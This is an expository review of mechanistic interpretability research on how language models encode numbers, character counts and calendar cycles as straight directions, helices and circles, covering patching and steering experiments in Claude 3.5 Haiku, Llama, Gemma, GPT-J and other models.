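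If searches from two starting points find the same direction, that shows the result is stable, but it doesn't rule out a dormant path. Makelov and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a mixture of equal parts disconnected and dormant directions works best, so repeated searches could all converge on that mixture.

The objection applies less to v₂, because v₂ is a principal component and does not depend on the model's answers. Hindupur and colleagues also compared u with the top principal component at the same position and used DAS only where principal components had little causal effect.

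They checked how much of v₁ lies in the space head 14 can write to. The head's output can occupy only 128 of the 3,584 dimensions, so a random direction would have about 19% of its length there, whereas v₁ has 81%. The head can evidently write most of v₁, but the patch also moves the activation along the part of v₁ that the head cannot write.

Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that DAS may find shortcuts but argue that the heads and neurons they traced partly reduce this concern. Those components do make a purely accidental path less plausible. However, the researchers found the 12 comparison neurons by following the effect of a patch, which shows where the patched signal goes but not whether the model needs those neurons.

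### What happens when a component is missing

To address this, Hindupur and colleagues set the 12 neurons to zero while the model answered ordinary prompts. They did this either at every token or only at the last digit of the final number. They used lists of 2 to 20 numbers, with 200 prompts for each length, and compared the results with those for random sets of 12 neurons. They show the accuracies only in a plot and do not use them to claim that the neurons are necessary.

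Zeroing the neurons tests whether the unpatched model needs them, whereas the earlier experiment froze them during a patch to test whether the patch acts through them.

Hindupur and colleagues mostly claim that their directions are sufficient to change the answer, not that the model needs them. Two kinds of path can hide the loss of a component. A redundant path is always active and carries the same information. A backup path becomes active only when the usual one fails. Suppose one head normally adds 3 to the score of the correct answer while a backup head adds nothing. If removing the first head causes the backup to add 2.5, the score falls by only 0.5, and the first head wrongly looks unimportant. Both Makelov and colleagues and Hindupur and colleagues cite McGrath and colleagues (2023), who found this kind of self-repair in language models and called it the hydra effect. Researchers can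 expose a backup by holding later components at their values from the normal run while they remove the earlier component. In the example, the score would then fall by the full 3.

Showing that a component is necessary is not enough either. Deleting a component that keeps activations at a workable scale could ruin every comparison, even if the component contained no information about numbers. Researchers therefore have to combine evidence from removal with evidence from editing and tracing.

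### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

The effect of an edit also depends on the text in which researchers make it. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, split the effect of a small step into three factors. Let p be the model's probabilities for the next token, and let c be a list with a 1 for every token that expresses the concept and a 0 for every other token. If v is the step and J is the matrix that converts small changes in the activation into changes in the logits, then

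change in the concept's probability ≈ σₚ(Jv) × σₚ(c) × Corrₚ(c, Jv)

where σₚ and Corrₚ are a standard deviation and a correlation, with each token weighted by its probability.

- Capacity, σₚ(Jv), is how strongly the step changes the logits relative to each other.
- Responsiveness, σₚ(c), is how easily the concept's probability can move in this context. If the concept's tokens have a total probability P, it equals √(P(1 − P)), which is small when P is near 0 or 1.
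- Alignment, Corrₚ(c, Jv), is how well the changes favour the concept's tokens over others. It can be negative.

Suppose a model has two possible answers, "6" with probability 0.9 and "1" with probability 0.1, and a step lowers the logit of "6" by 1 and raises the logit of "1" by 1. For the answer "1", capacity is 0.6, responsiveness is 0.3 and alignment is 1, so the formula predicts that its probability will rise by 0.18. If "1" starts at a probability of 0.01, the formula predicts a rise of only about 0.02 from the same step.

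Shafran and Geva measured the factors for 50 concepts, such as expressions of trust and geographic locations, in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They drew 16,000 passages from web text. For each concept, they took the difference between the average activations for texts with and without it, and moved activations along that direction. They compared cases in the top and bottom quarters of each factor. Low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%. Low alignment could reverse the effect, so that moving activations along a direction associated with a concept suppressed the concept.

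Capacity was concentrated in a few directions. The median effective number of directions ranged from 23 to 47 across the models, about 1% of the available dimensions. Linear probes often pointed partly outside these directions. When Shafran and Geva restricted probes to 128 high-capacity directions, median steering performance improved by 17% in Llama and 118% in Gemma. Qwen and Mistral improved less than Gemma. Median accuracy at detecting the concept fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

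The best direction also changed with the context. When the most effective direction for a concept in one passage was tried in a second passage, it reached at most 40% of the alignment of the second passage's own best direction, and less than 10% in early layers. A high IIA for u in one fixed prompt about maxima is therefore weak evidence that u controls comparisons in other sentences. A failed patch is also weak evidence that a direction is irrelevant, since the context may allow little change in the answer.

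These factors measure what a step would do, which is different from what the model normally does. In Makelov's toy network, changing the dormant unit's activation has a larger effect than changing the signal-carrying unit's activation by the same amount (2 versus 1), but the dormant unit's activation never changes in normal runs. To estimate a direction's role in those runs, researchers also need to know how much activations vary along it without intervention.

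### Separating the line from the curve

The most direct test of whether a model uses the line or the curve is to change one while holding the other fixed. For a direction u of length one, the two edits are

linear component only: x′ = x + uuᵀ(x_clean − x)

remainder only: x′ = x + (I − uuᵀ)(x_clean − x)

where I is the matrix that leaves a vector unchanged. On the parabola (t, t²), with the first axis as u, let the original value be 1 and the clean value 3. A model that uses only the linear component and a model that looks for the nearest point on the curve would then treat the edited activations as very different values:

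| Copied from the value 3 | Edited activation | Value by linear component | Value by nearest point on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Linear component | (3, 1) | 3 | about 1.3 |
| Remainder | (1, 9) | 1 | about 2.9 |
| Both | (3, 9) | 3 | 3 |

None of the following experiments changed only the remainder while holding the linear component fixed. Hindupur and colleagues copied either the component along u or the entire activation. Heinzerling and Inui, and El-Shangiti and colleagues, edited straight directions and left the remainder unchanged. Makelov and colleagues split a direction into the part that later components can receive and the part they can't, rather than separating line from curve. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compare paths of different shapes, but a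 path along a curve generally changes the linear component and the remainder together.

The anomaly with u shows why that edit would need care. In a real model, (I − uuᵀ) keeps everything except the component along u, including the identity of the digits and the wording of the prompt, so a large effect might not come from the curve. A narrower edit would average the activations for each number, subtract the component along u, and swap only what remains. Both edits also create combinations that the model never produces, such as (3, 1) in the parabola example. Researchers would therefore need to compare each edit with a random change of the same size to tell whether the model responds to the number or only to an unfamiliar activation.

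## When does a model compute with the curve itself?

Finding the larger of two numbers requires only their order, which a straight direction can represent. Deciding whether another word fits on a line of text requires the distance between the number of characters already on the line and the number it can hold. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, traced this decision through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by their employer, Anthropic. They concluded that attention heads measure this distance by rotating one curve against another.

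### Where to break a line

Source code, emails and scanned articles often have lines of limited width. To continue such a text, a model has to predict a newline token whenever the next word would not fit. The main example in the study has a limit of 50 characters. Its first two lines have 49 and 47 characters, and the third has 42 so far: "element with atomic number 13, also called". A space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should break the line. If the text describes element 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which brings the line to 46 and fits.

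The model receives only a sequence of tokens, without a visible margin or a label for how many characters each token contains. It also has to infer the line limit from earlier lines, which may not determine it exactly. Here the first line has 49 characters, and the next word, "the", would have brought it to 53 but moved to the second line, so the limit could be anything from 49 to 52. Gurnee and colleagues did not establish whether Haiku makes the best possible inference from such evidence.

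Most of the measurements used a collection of prose that was stripped of its line breaks and rewrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted newlines in the right places with high probability at every width.

### A good probe and a twisted curve

A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 predicted the number of characters since the last newline with an R² of 0.985. The count could still lie on a curve, since the semicircle of ages scored just as high. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations after layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150, and the averages traced a twisting curve. The first six principal components captured 95% of the variance in these averages. The curve looks like a helix in the first three components and twists in a more complicated way in the next three.

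Despite the high R², the probe's errors are also large enough to matter for this task. If the counts ran evenly from 1 to 150, an R² of 0.985 would leave a typical error of about 5 characters, and "aluminum" exceeds the limit by only one. A classifier that chose among the 150 possible counts also had a typical error of 5, so the count itself seems to be noisy in these early layers, and the straightness of the probe is not the only cause of the error.

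The researchers first noticed the count through a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once. Ten of its 10 million features responded smoothly to the character count. At the word "called" in the aluminum example, two were active, one that responds to counts of about 35 to 55 and another to about 45 to 65. Most counts activate two neighbouring features, whose relative strengths indicate where the count lies between them. Weighted sums of the ten feature directions closely reproduce the whole curve, with slight kinks near each direction. The features' ranges widen as the count grows, so they distinguish long lines less finely than short ones.

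### Why the curve ripples

A model could give each of the 150 counts its own perpendicular direction, but that would use 150 dimensions for a single quantity. It could instead place the counts along one line. Neighbouring counts would need to be far enough apart to distinguish despite noise, so count 150 would have to lie at least 149 times that minimum distance from count 1. Transformers also rescale the residual stream before each attention and MLP layer, which removes most differences in length and leaves differences in angle. Seen from the origin, a straight line covers at most 180°, so all 150 counts would have to fit within that angle.

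A curve in a few dimensions avoids both problems, because the vectors can have similar lengths and still point in different directions. To find the curve's shape, Gurnee and colleagues started from an ideal table of similarities, in which each count's vector is similar to those of nearby counts and perpendicular to all the others. They joined the ends of the range to simplify the mathematics. The best approximation in a few dimensions keeps only the largest waves in the table.

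Suppose the ideal peak is so narrow that all the waves have about the same weight, and only five dimensions are available. The similarity that remains is

similarity = (1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ) / 5

where θ is the angle between two counts on the closed loop. It is 1 at θ = 0 and falls to 0 at 72°, but then it drops to −0.25 at about 104° and rises again to 0.2 at 180°. Five dimensions do not have enough room to keep all the distant counts perpendicular, so the similarity overshoots and rebounds. The researchers call this pattern ringing, and it corresponds to ripples in the curve. They found it in Haiku's average activations, in the probes and in the feature directions. It also appeared in a simulation in which 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere attracted their near neighbours and repelled the rest.

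The argument shows that a rippled curve is an efficient way to keep many values distinct in a small space, but training may have produced the curve for another reason, since the statistics of text can create similar waves.

### Removing and replacing the count

Gurnee and colleagues zeroed the activation's projection onto the leading principal components of the count in a single early layer. The model's predictions became much worse where the next token was a newline, but not elsewhere. This is evidence that the model normally uses this part of the activation to predict line breaks.

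They also replaced the count in the aluminum example. If μ_c is the average activation for a count of c, the edit at the word "called" was

x′ = x − μ₄₂ + μ_c

The researchers made the edit in three adjacent early layers, and gave the preceding token a count six lower so that the two counts would be consistent. Without the edit, the probability of a newline was 0.79. Replacing only the six-dimensional part of the average was enough to change whether the model broke the line. The study plots the sizes of both effects but gives no percentages in the text.

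Neither experiment separates the curve from its linear component, because each edit changes both. The argument that the model computes with the curve itself therefore depends on how later components use the curve.

### Building the count from token lengths

Haiku's token embeddings, the vectors in its lookup table, encode each token's length. The average embeddings for each length from 1 to 14 characters form a rough circle in their first two principal components. Attention heads in the first two layers then add up these lengths, and they influence the count about four times as much as the MLPs do.

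Gurnee and colleagues explain the basic idea with an imaginary attention head. It gives, say, 5% of its attention to each token since the last newline and the rest to the newline. From each token it copies a vector whose length is proportional to the token's number of characters, and from the newline it copies nothing. After ten tokens of four characters each, the output is 0.05 × 40 = 2 units long. The output grows along a straight ray as the character count rises, but the head runs out of attention after 20 tokens.

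In the real model, one head in layer 0 attends to the newline for about the first four tokens of a line, and during that time its output indicates a count of roughly 5 to 20. Once it stops attending to the newline, its output indicates a count of about 40, adjusted down if the recent tokens are short and up if they are long. Other heads do the same over different stretches of the line.

The output of each layer-0 head is nearly straight, but the sum of the outputs is curved. For example, suppose one head's output grows to the right over the first 20 characters and then stops, while another's grows upwards from character 20 to 40. Their sum bends, moving right and then up. Five heads in layer 0 together predict the count with an R² of 0.93. Heads in layer 1 refine this estimate, and 11 heads across the two layers reach 0.97.

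The model seems to measure the line width in a similar way, by counting the characters between one newline and the next. It stores the result at the newline token. The researchers did not work out how it combines the widths of several earlier lines.

### Why the comparison needs more than one dimension

The current count and the line width are at different token positions. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads, which they call boundary heads, that compare the two through their attention scores. An attention score is the dot product of a query vector computed at the current token and a key vector computed at an earlier one. A boundary head should give the newline a high score when the count i is slightly below the line width j.

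A single number at each position cannot do this. The score would be a product

f(i)g(j)

and for a given document g(j) is fixed. As the line gets longer, the score then peaks wherever f is largest, or where f is smallest if g(j) is negative. A head that gave its highest score at 45 characters on a 50-character line would also do so at 45 characters on a 100-character line, as long as g has the same sign for both. The peak cannot stay a fixed distance from the end.

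On a circle it can. If the count i lies at the angle θᵢ and the width j at θⱼ, and the head rotates the count by an angle φ, the score is

cos(θᵢ − θⱼ + φ)

Take 10 degrees per character and a target gap of 5 characters, so that φ = 50°. The score depends only on the gap j − i:

| Count | Line width | Gap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 0.643 |
| 45 | 50 | 5 | 1 |
| 40 | 50 | 10 | 0.643 |
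| 95 | 100 | 5 | 1 |

The rotation is a linear operation, so the head can perform it with its ordinary weights.

One circle would not be enough for long lines. At 10 degrees per character, the score repeats every 36 characters, so a gap of 41 would get the same score as a gap of 5. At 2 degrees per character, it would not repeat for 180 characters, but the peak would be flat, falling only to 0.985 when the gap is off by 5. Averaging the scores from circles with 2, 6 and 10 degrees per character, each rotated to suit the target gap, reduces both problems. The average is 1 at the target, 0.83 when the gap is off by 5 and 0.17 when it is off by 36. The faster waves that make the curve ripple can thus make the comparison more precise.

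Haiku's weights fit this description. Gurnee and colleagues trained one set of probes for the character count and another for the line width, and compared their directions. In the residual stream, each count's probe was most similar to the probe for the equal line width, but the cosine similarity never exceeded about 0.25. After they applied a boundary head's query and key weights to the probes, the similarity rose to almost 1, and each count best matched a slightly larger width. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such structure.

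The argument from products rules out a single number, but not a straight line in a space with an extra constant coordinate. With a query of (i, 1) and a key of (1, −j), the score is i − j, which rises steadily towards the end of a line of text, whatever its width. A head could use this score to detect that the boundary was near. It could not produce a peak at a chosen gap, because for a fixed width the score is a linear function of the count. The range of scores would also be large. Haiku's heads do have peaks, which is the reason to think that the model uses the curve.

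Rotation is needed partly because the comparison happens inside an attention score. Qwen2.5 instead copies the first number to the position of the second and adds the two along separate straight directions before its neurons compare them. With both numbers at one position, a weighted sum could give j − i without any curve.

### Several heads with different offsets

One peak leaves an ambiguity. In the example above, gaps of 0 and 10 have the same score. A second head with a target gap of 10 would tell them apart:

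| Characters remaining | Head with target 5 | Head with target 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.643 | −0.174 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.643 |
| 10 | 0.643 | 1 |

Haiku has several boundary heads, usually in groups of about three within a layer. Gurnee and colleagues report that one of them has similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining. Its output changes most between 0 and 10 characters and between 15 and 20. A second head's output changes most between 10 and 20, and a third's between 5 and 15. Each head's output is nearly straight, but their sum is a curve that spaces the values evenly. Two principal components capture 92% of the variance in the number of characters remaining.

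The researchers repeated both interventions on this two-dimensional space. Removing it strongly affected predictions only where the next token was a newline, and replacing the average for one number of remaining characters with the average for another changed the newline prediction in the aluminum example. These results show that the comparison's outcome affects the newline prediction. Like the earlier interventions, these two do not change the curve while holding its linear component fixed. They also do not test the rotation. Testing it would require changing the angle in a boundary head and checking whether the line breaks move by the corresponding number of characters.

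### A straight boundary for the final decision

Whether to break a line depends on both the number of characters remaining and the length of the next token. If eight characters remain, "tin" fits but "aluminum" does not, counting the space before it. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations about 90% of the way through the network for each value of the two quantities, from 1 to 15. The representations of the two quantities lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces and are only moderately curved. They may need less curvature than the representation of the 150 character counts because they cover a smaller range.

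When the model adds two perpendicular quantities, a flat boundary can separate words that are too long from words that fit. The researchers took such a boundary from three dimensions of the averages and applied it to individual activations. Its AUC was 0.91, meaning that when given one place that needs a newline and one that does not, it ranked them correctly 91% of the time. Some errors occur because the test treats the model's guesses about the next word as always correct. The researchers did not intervene on this boundary, so the result shows that a linear decision would work reasonably well, but not that the model decides in exactly this way.

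Features found by the crosscoder support the general account. The most influential one in the aluminum example is active when the next word would exceed the line width, and it raises the probability of a newline while lowering that of "aluminum". Other features suppress the newline when the word just fits. Haiku's predictions at the end of a line differ considerably from its predictions for the same text without line breaks, so it does not seem to simply move the probability of every word that is too long to the newline.

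### Strings that disrupt the count

If particular heads find the start of the line by attending to the last newline, a string that draws their attention elsewhere should disturb the count. Gurnee and colleagues looked for other uses of these heads and found that some also attend to "@@", which marks sections in git diffs (lists of changes to code). A line's text may effectively start after this string.

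The researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum example without changing the length of the lines. The heads attended to it as well as to the newline, and the model failed to predict the next newline. To check whether any odd string would do the same, the researchers tried 180 two-character sequences. Most reduced the probability of a newline only moderately, and it usually remained the top prediction. The few that strongly disrupted the prediction were mostly related to code or served as separators, such as ">>" and "}}". Sequences that drew more attention away from the usual positions also tended to lower the probability more. "@@" even misled the model when it was explicitly prompted to compare the lengths of two texts.

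This is good evidence for the role of the heads, since the researchers predicted a failure from what they knew about the mechanism and changed only the input. It is weaker evidence about the curve, because a model that stored the count along a straight line would make the same mistake if its heads started counting from the wrong place.

### Evidence from open models

Haiku's weights are not public, so outside researchers cannot repeat the interventions or inspect the boundary heads. The detailed account also does not cover words that take several tokens, documents whose line width changes, or the model's uncertainty about its own count. Open models provide an independent check on parts of the account.

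T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and tested several families, including Pythia, a set of open models released in many sizes. The table shows some of the results:

| Model | Newlines predicted correctly | Best probe R² | Layer | Variance in first three components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.868 | 11 | 93.9% |
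| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.852 | 5 | 95.3% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.724 | 6 | 97.4% |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.744 | 3 | 95.4% |

The stronger models have smooth curves and, where T-Tech examined them, features that each respond to a limited range of counts. The probes work best at later layers than they do in Haiku. No size of GPT-2 predicted more than 19.7% of newlines correctly, and its probe score reached only 0.363. But the two Pythia models have similar probe scores and very different accuracy, so a model can encode the count without using it well. T-Tech did not intervene on any of the models.

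In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) intervened on Llama-3.1-8B. They measured how many characters too early the model predicted its first line break, allowing for the length of the next word. In their set-up, a break cannot come too late. When they removed the three leading components of the character count at layer 5, the average error on 150-character lines rose from 7.6 to 22.5 characters, while removing three random directions had no effect. This result adds to Anthropic's evidence that this part of the activation matters.

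Their other results give less support to the exact shape. They fitted a helix by training three probes, one for the count itself and two for its position on a circle. Removing these three directions increased errors on lines longer than 150 characters but had little effect on shorter ones, so the model evidently has enough information about the count elsewhere. The helix also makes about one full turn over 150 characters and doesn't make a second when the lines are longer. It explains 69% of the variance for counts of 20 to 150 but 18% for counts of 20 to 300. The length of the turn may therefore reflect the range the researchers used to fit the curve more than a fixed unit in the model.

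Todd and colleagues then trained a small add-on to the model's weights. They did not reward correct line breaks, but instead trained the activations at layer 5 to match a chosen shape. The errors below are averages over lines of up to 300 characters:

| Training target | Average error (characters) |
|---|---|
| No further training | 13.5 |
| Helix | 7.3 |
| Count predicted by a linear probe | 7.9 |
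| Evenly spaced line | 8.4 |
| Circle without the linear part | 8.2 |
| Helix in three random directions | 10.6 |
| Correct next tokens (ordinary training) | 4.6 |

The helix was the best geometric target, but training the count along a single straight direction gave about 90% of the improvement. This doesn't rule out a role for the curve, because the add-on can also change other parts of the activation as it learns. When the researchers copied only the improved helix coordinates into the original model, the error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9, so most of the benefit must have come from changes outside the helix.

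These interventions act on the representation of the count, not on the heads that compare it with the line width. The closest evidence about that comparison in an open model comes from Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*. They found that when Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct is asked to write a sentence of a fixed length ending in a given word, a circuit compares the current position with the target length to estimate how much remains. They report that the circuit's geometry follows the same pattern as that of a circuit found earlier in a frontier model, and that Llama also uses the circuit when it must infer the target length from context. This extends the account to another model and other counting tasks, but it is not a fully independent replication because two of the three researchers also worked on the Haiku study.

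## Do models go round a circle to add numbers, days and months?

A circle seems well suited to counting months. If the months are spaced 30° apart, with January at 30°, then August is at 240°. Counting six months forward from August adds 180°, which gives 420°. This is the same position as 60°, which is February. A model that counted by rotation would not need a separate step to start again after December.

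Small networks trained only on modular addition, in which the count restarts at a fixed number, do add by going round a circle. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example 55 + 71 = 13, which is correct if the count restarts at 113. The usual method takes two steps, adding to get 126 and then subtracting 113. On a circle with 113 positions, 126 steps from 0 end at position 13, so rotation does both at once. A large language model learns from general text, and it may answer calendar questions in some other way even if its representations of the months form a circle.

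### A search for circles

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for circles without choosing the concepts in advance. They called a feature with several dimensions irreducible if no rotation of its axes splits it into statistically independent parts or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude are reducible if they vary independently. Dog breeds are also reducible if each has its own direction and only one is active at a time. A circle is irreducible because each coordinate restricts the other to at most two values.

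A sparse autoencoder tends to cover a circle with many similar directions. The researchers therefore grouped an autoencoder's directions by cosine similarity and plotted the part of the activations that each group accounted for. In GPT-2 small, they sorted about 25,000 directions into 1,000 groups and inspected about half of them. One group's plot showed the weekdays in order around a circle, another showed the months, and a third showed the years of the twentieth century. In Mistral 7B, they inspected about 2,000 groups and found the weekdays and months again, but no other obvious case. They do not know whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

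To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues wrote 49 prompts that pair each day of the week with each offset from one to seven days. One example is "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is". They also wrote 144 similar prompts for months.

| Model | Weekdays correct, of 49 | Months correct, of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
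| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 does about as well as guessing, which would give about 7 correct answers for days and 12 for months. It therefore has circles for both but cannot add days or months. The two larger models can, at least for months, but they fail when the same kind of problem is written as "5 + 3 (mod 7)".

### Changing the day on its circle

The main experiment changed the starting day or month at its own token. Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map from the five leading principal components to the point

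(cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7))

where α numbers the days from 0 to 6. For months, they used 12 in place of 7. To turn Monday into Thursday, they moved the activation to Thursday's point in this plane and set everything outside the plane to its average over all the prompts. They then measured how far the logits shifted from the old answer towards the new one.

In early layers, this edit worked almost as well as copying the entire activation from a prompt about the new day, and usually better than copying the five principal components and leaving the rest unchanged. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where attention heads copy the day to the final token. When the researchers moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle, the answers suggested that Mistral determines the day from the point's angle.

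Editing the circle found with the sparse autoencoder also shifted Mistral toward the new answer. At layer 8, the average logit difference was −2.01, compared with −2.58 for a plane fitted to the task (lower means a stronger preference for the new answer). At layer 6, the autoencoder's plane still gave −2.32, while the plane fitted at layer 8 had no useful effect (0.03). The autoencoder's circle therefore seems less specific to one layer.

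The edit averages out everything outside the plane, so it tests the circle more directly than a patch that leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Since a circle has no linear component, the models can evidently identify the starting day without a linear component at that token.

The edit supports the claim that the model uses the circle to identify the starting day. Engels and colleagues concluded more broadly that the circles are "the fundamental unit of computation" in these tasks, but a model that converted Thursday into a number and added the offset without going round the circle would respond to the edit in the same way.

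The researchers also looked for a circle of answers at the final token. The leading principal components in layer 25 of Mistral did not show one, but the answers formed a clear circle after the researchers subtracted everything that the starting day or the offset alone could predict. They suggested that late MLPs might add angles, but did not test this.

### Adding numbers by adding angles

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) proposed that models add ordinary numbers by rotation. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0%. Each number in these sums is a single token, so the models did not have to combine digits from different positions.

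The researchers first looked for repeating patterns in GPT-J's activations for the numbers 0 to 360. After the first layer, the strongest patterns had periods of 2, 5 and 10, although the period of 2 disappeared from this analysis when they included 361. The numbers 0 to 99 also lay roughly in order along the first principal component. To combine these patterns, they modelled the activation for a number a as

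x(a) = C·B(a)

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …] for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Kantamneni and Tegmark used regression to fit the matrix C, which assigns a direction in activation space to each entry of B. The first entry moves the activation along a line, and each cosine and sine pair is a Fourier feature, which moves it round a circle. The result is an ordinary helix when there is one period, but with four periods the activation goes round four circles at different speeds as it moves along the line. They included the period of 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10.

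Circles are useful for addition because the angle for a + b is the sum of the angles for a and b. A model can find the new position from the old coordinates with the identities

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

Take 6 + 8 on the circle with a period of 10, where each unit is 36°. The number 6 lies at 216°, with coordinates (−0.809, −0.588), and 8 lies at 288°, with coordinates (0.309, −0.951). The identities give

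cos(A + B) = (−0.809)(0.309) − (−0.588)(−0.951) = −0.809

sin(A + B) = (−0.588)(0.309) + (−0.809)(−0.951) = 0.588

These are the coordinates of 144°, which is position 4, the last digit of 14. The other circles help to determine the rest of the number. One simple way to combine them is to score each possible answer n by adding up cos(2π(14 − n)/T) for the four periods:

| Possible answer | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 100 | Total |
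|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 15 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 24 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 114 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The numbers 14 and 15 are almost in the same place on the largest circle, but the short periods clearly separate them. The answer 24 scores much closer to 14 than 15 does, and 114 gets the same score as 14, so the model needs the line or a longer period to tell 14 and 114 apart.

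GPT-J's mistakes fit this pattern. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether the model was failing to carry, and found that answers that were 10 too low were not significantly more common when the last digits required a carry.

This procedure is called the Clock algorithm, a name that comes from work on small networks. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the helices for the two numbers to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then produce a helix for the sum, and MLPs in layers 19 to 27 use it to raise the logit of the answer.

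### How much of addition the helix explains

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by patching. They ran the model on a sum, replaced the activation of its first number with the fitted value for another number, a, and measured the increase in the logit of the answer that would be correct with a as the first number. The table compares the helix with other fits, each at its best layer. The principal components and the polynomial have nine terms each, like the helix.

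| Problem | Helix | Circles without the line | Principal components | Polynomial | Entire activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 | 8.34 |
| a − 23 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 | 7.45 |
| a × 1.5 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 | 7.86 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 5.48 |

For addition and subtraction, the helix does better than the first nine principal components, even though these capture as much variance as any nine directions can. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no causal effect. Removing the helix directions from the activation impaired addition about as much as removing the entire activation, which is good evidence that GPT-J normally needs these directions to add. For multiplication and division, the principal components do better, so the helix leaves out some structure that matters for those operations.

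Leaving out the line lowers the score for addition only from 7.21 to 6.83, but this may understate how much the linear component matters, because the circles retain some of the line's information. The numbers 0 to 99 go round the largest circle just once, and that circle's sine direction overlaps with the direction of the line.

A model could in principle also add numbers by adding their positions along a straight line, but the line is not precise enough. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number representations with an R² of 0.997, which for numbers from 0 to 99 means a typical error of about 1.6. An error of this size would rarely affect a comparison between 60 and 10, but it is enough to make an exact sum wrong. For sums under 100, adding positions along the line gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time.

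The researchers found helices for a and b going into the middle MLPs and a helix for a + b coming out, but could not isolate the central step in between, the multiplication of cosines and sines. They therefore offer the trigonometric identities only as a hypothesis. The sum helix also had a weaker effect in Llama-3.1-8B, and they suspect that Llama uses additional methods, perhaps because of its gated MLPs.

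*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2024) gives a different account of addition in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models. In this "bag of heuristics", each neuron responds to a simple pattern, and some neurons directly raise the logits of answers that fit it. For "226 − 68 =", one such neuron raises the logits of answers between 150 and 180. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons in each middle or late layer were enough for the model to answer correctly, and 91% of the most important neurons matched at least one heuristic.

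Nikankin and colleagues regard Fourier features as only part of this mechanism. But the two accounts can describe the same neuron. For example, a neuron that responds when both numbers are odd follows a simple rule and also responds with a period of 2. The accounts differ mainly on whether such neurons form a single algorithm or a collection of separate rules.

### Calendar questions in Llama

In *Arithmetic in the Wild* (May 2026), Feucht, Haklay and colleagues examined which circles Llama-3.1-8B uses to answer calendar questions. They asked the model about months, weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock, with offsets of up to two full cycles, and compared these questions with ordinary sums of numbers from 1 to 100. The last two columns of the table split all the calendar questions by whether the count passes the end of the cycle, as it does for six months after August.

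| Task | Correct, offsets within one cycle | Correct, all offsets | Correct, count stays within the cycle | Correct, count passes the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 82% | 65% | 100% | 55% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 71% | 95% | 65% |
| Hours | 97% | 71% | 100% | 61% |

The model got 97% of the ordinary sums right. On a circle of months, going four months forward from November is the same rotation as going four months forward from January, so a model that added by rotating should be equally accurate on both. The lower accuracy on sums that go past the end of the cycle suggests that the model treats January as a starting point.

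Accuracy alone does not settle the question. In the test by Engels and colleagues, the older Llama 3 8B missed only one of the 144 month prompts, 78 of which run past December. The wording and scoring may account for part of the difference, since that test considered only months as answers.

### Where the model combines the inputs

Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search at the final token to find subspaces for the starting value, the offset and the result. For example, copying the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer from June to December. They searched separately for each task. The clearest change occurred at the MLP in layer 18, with these interchange intervention accuracies:

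| Task | Starting value, before the MLP | Offset, before the MLP | Result, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

After this MLP, accuracy for the starting month falls by about 80 percentage points, and patching the result starts to work. The MLP therefore seems to combine the two inputs. The same change occurs in ordinary addition, although the two numbers are harder to separate.

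The researchers could recover the circle of starting months or days at the input token across the layers, but they could not reliably find the circle of answers at the final token until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the model had formed the result. If the model had calculated the result by rotating the month circle, the result should already have been a point on that circle at layer 18.

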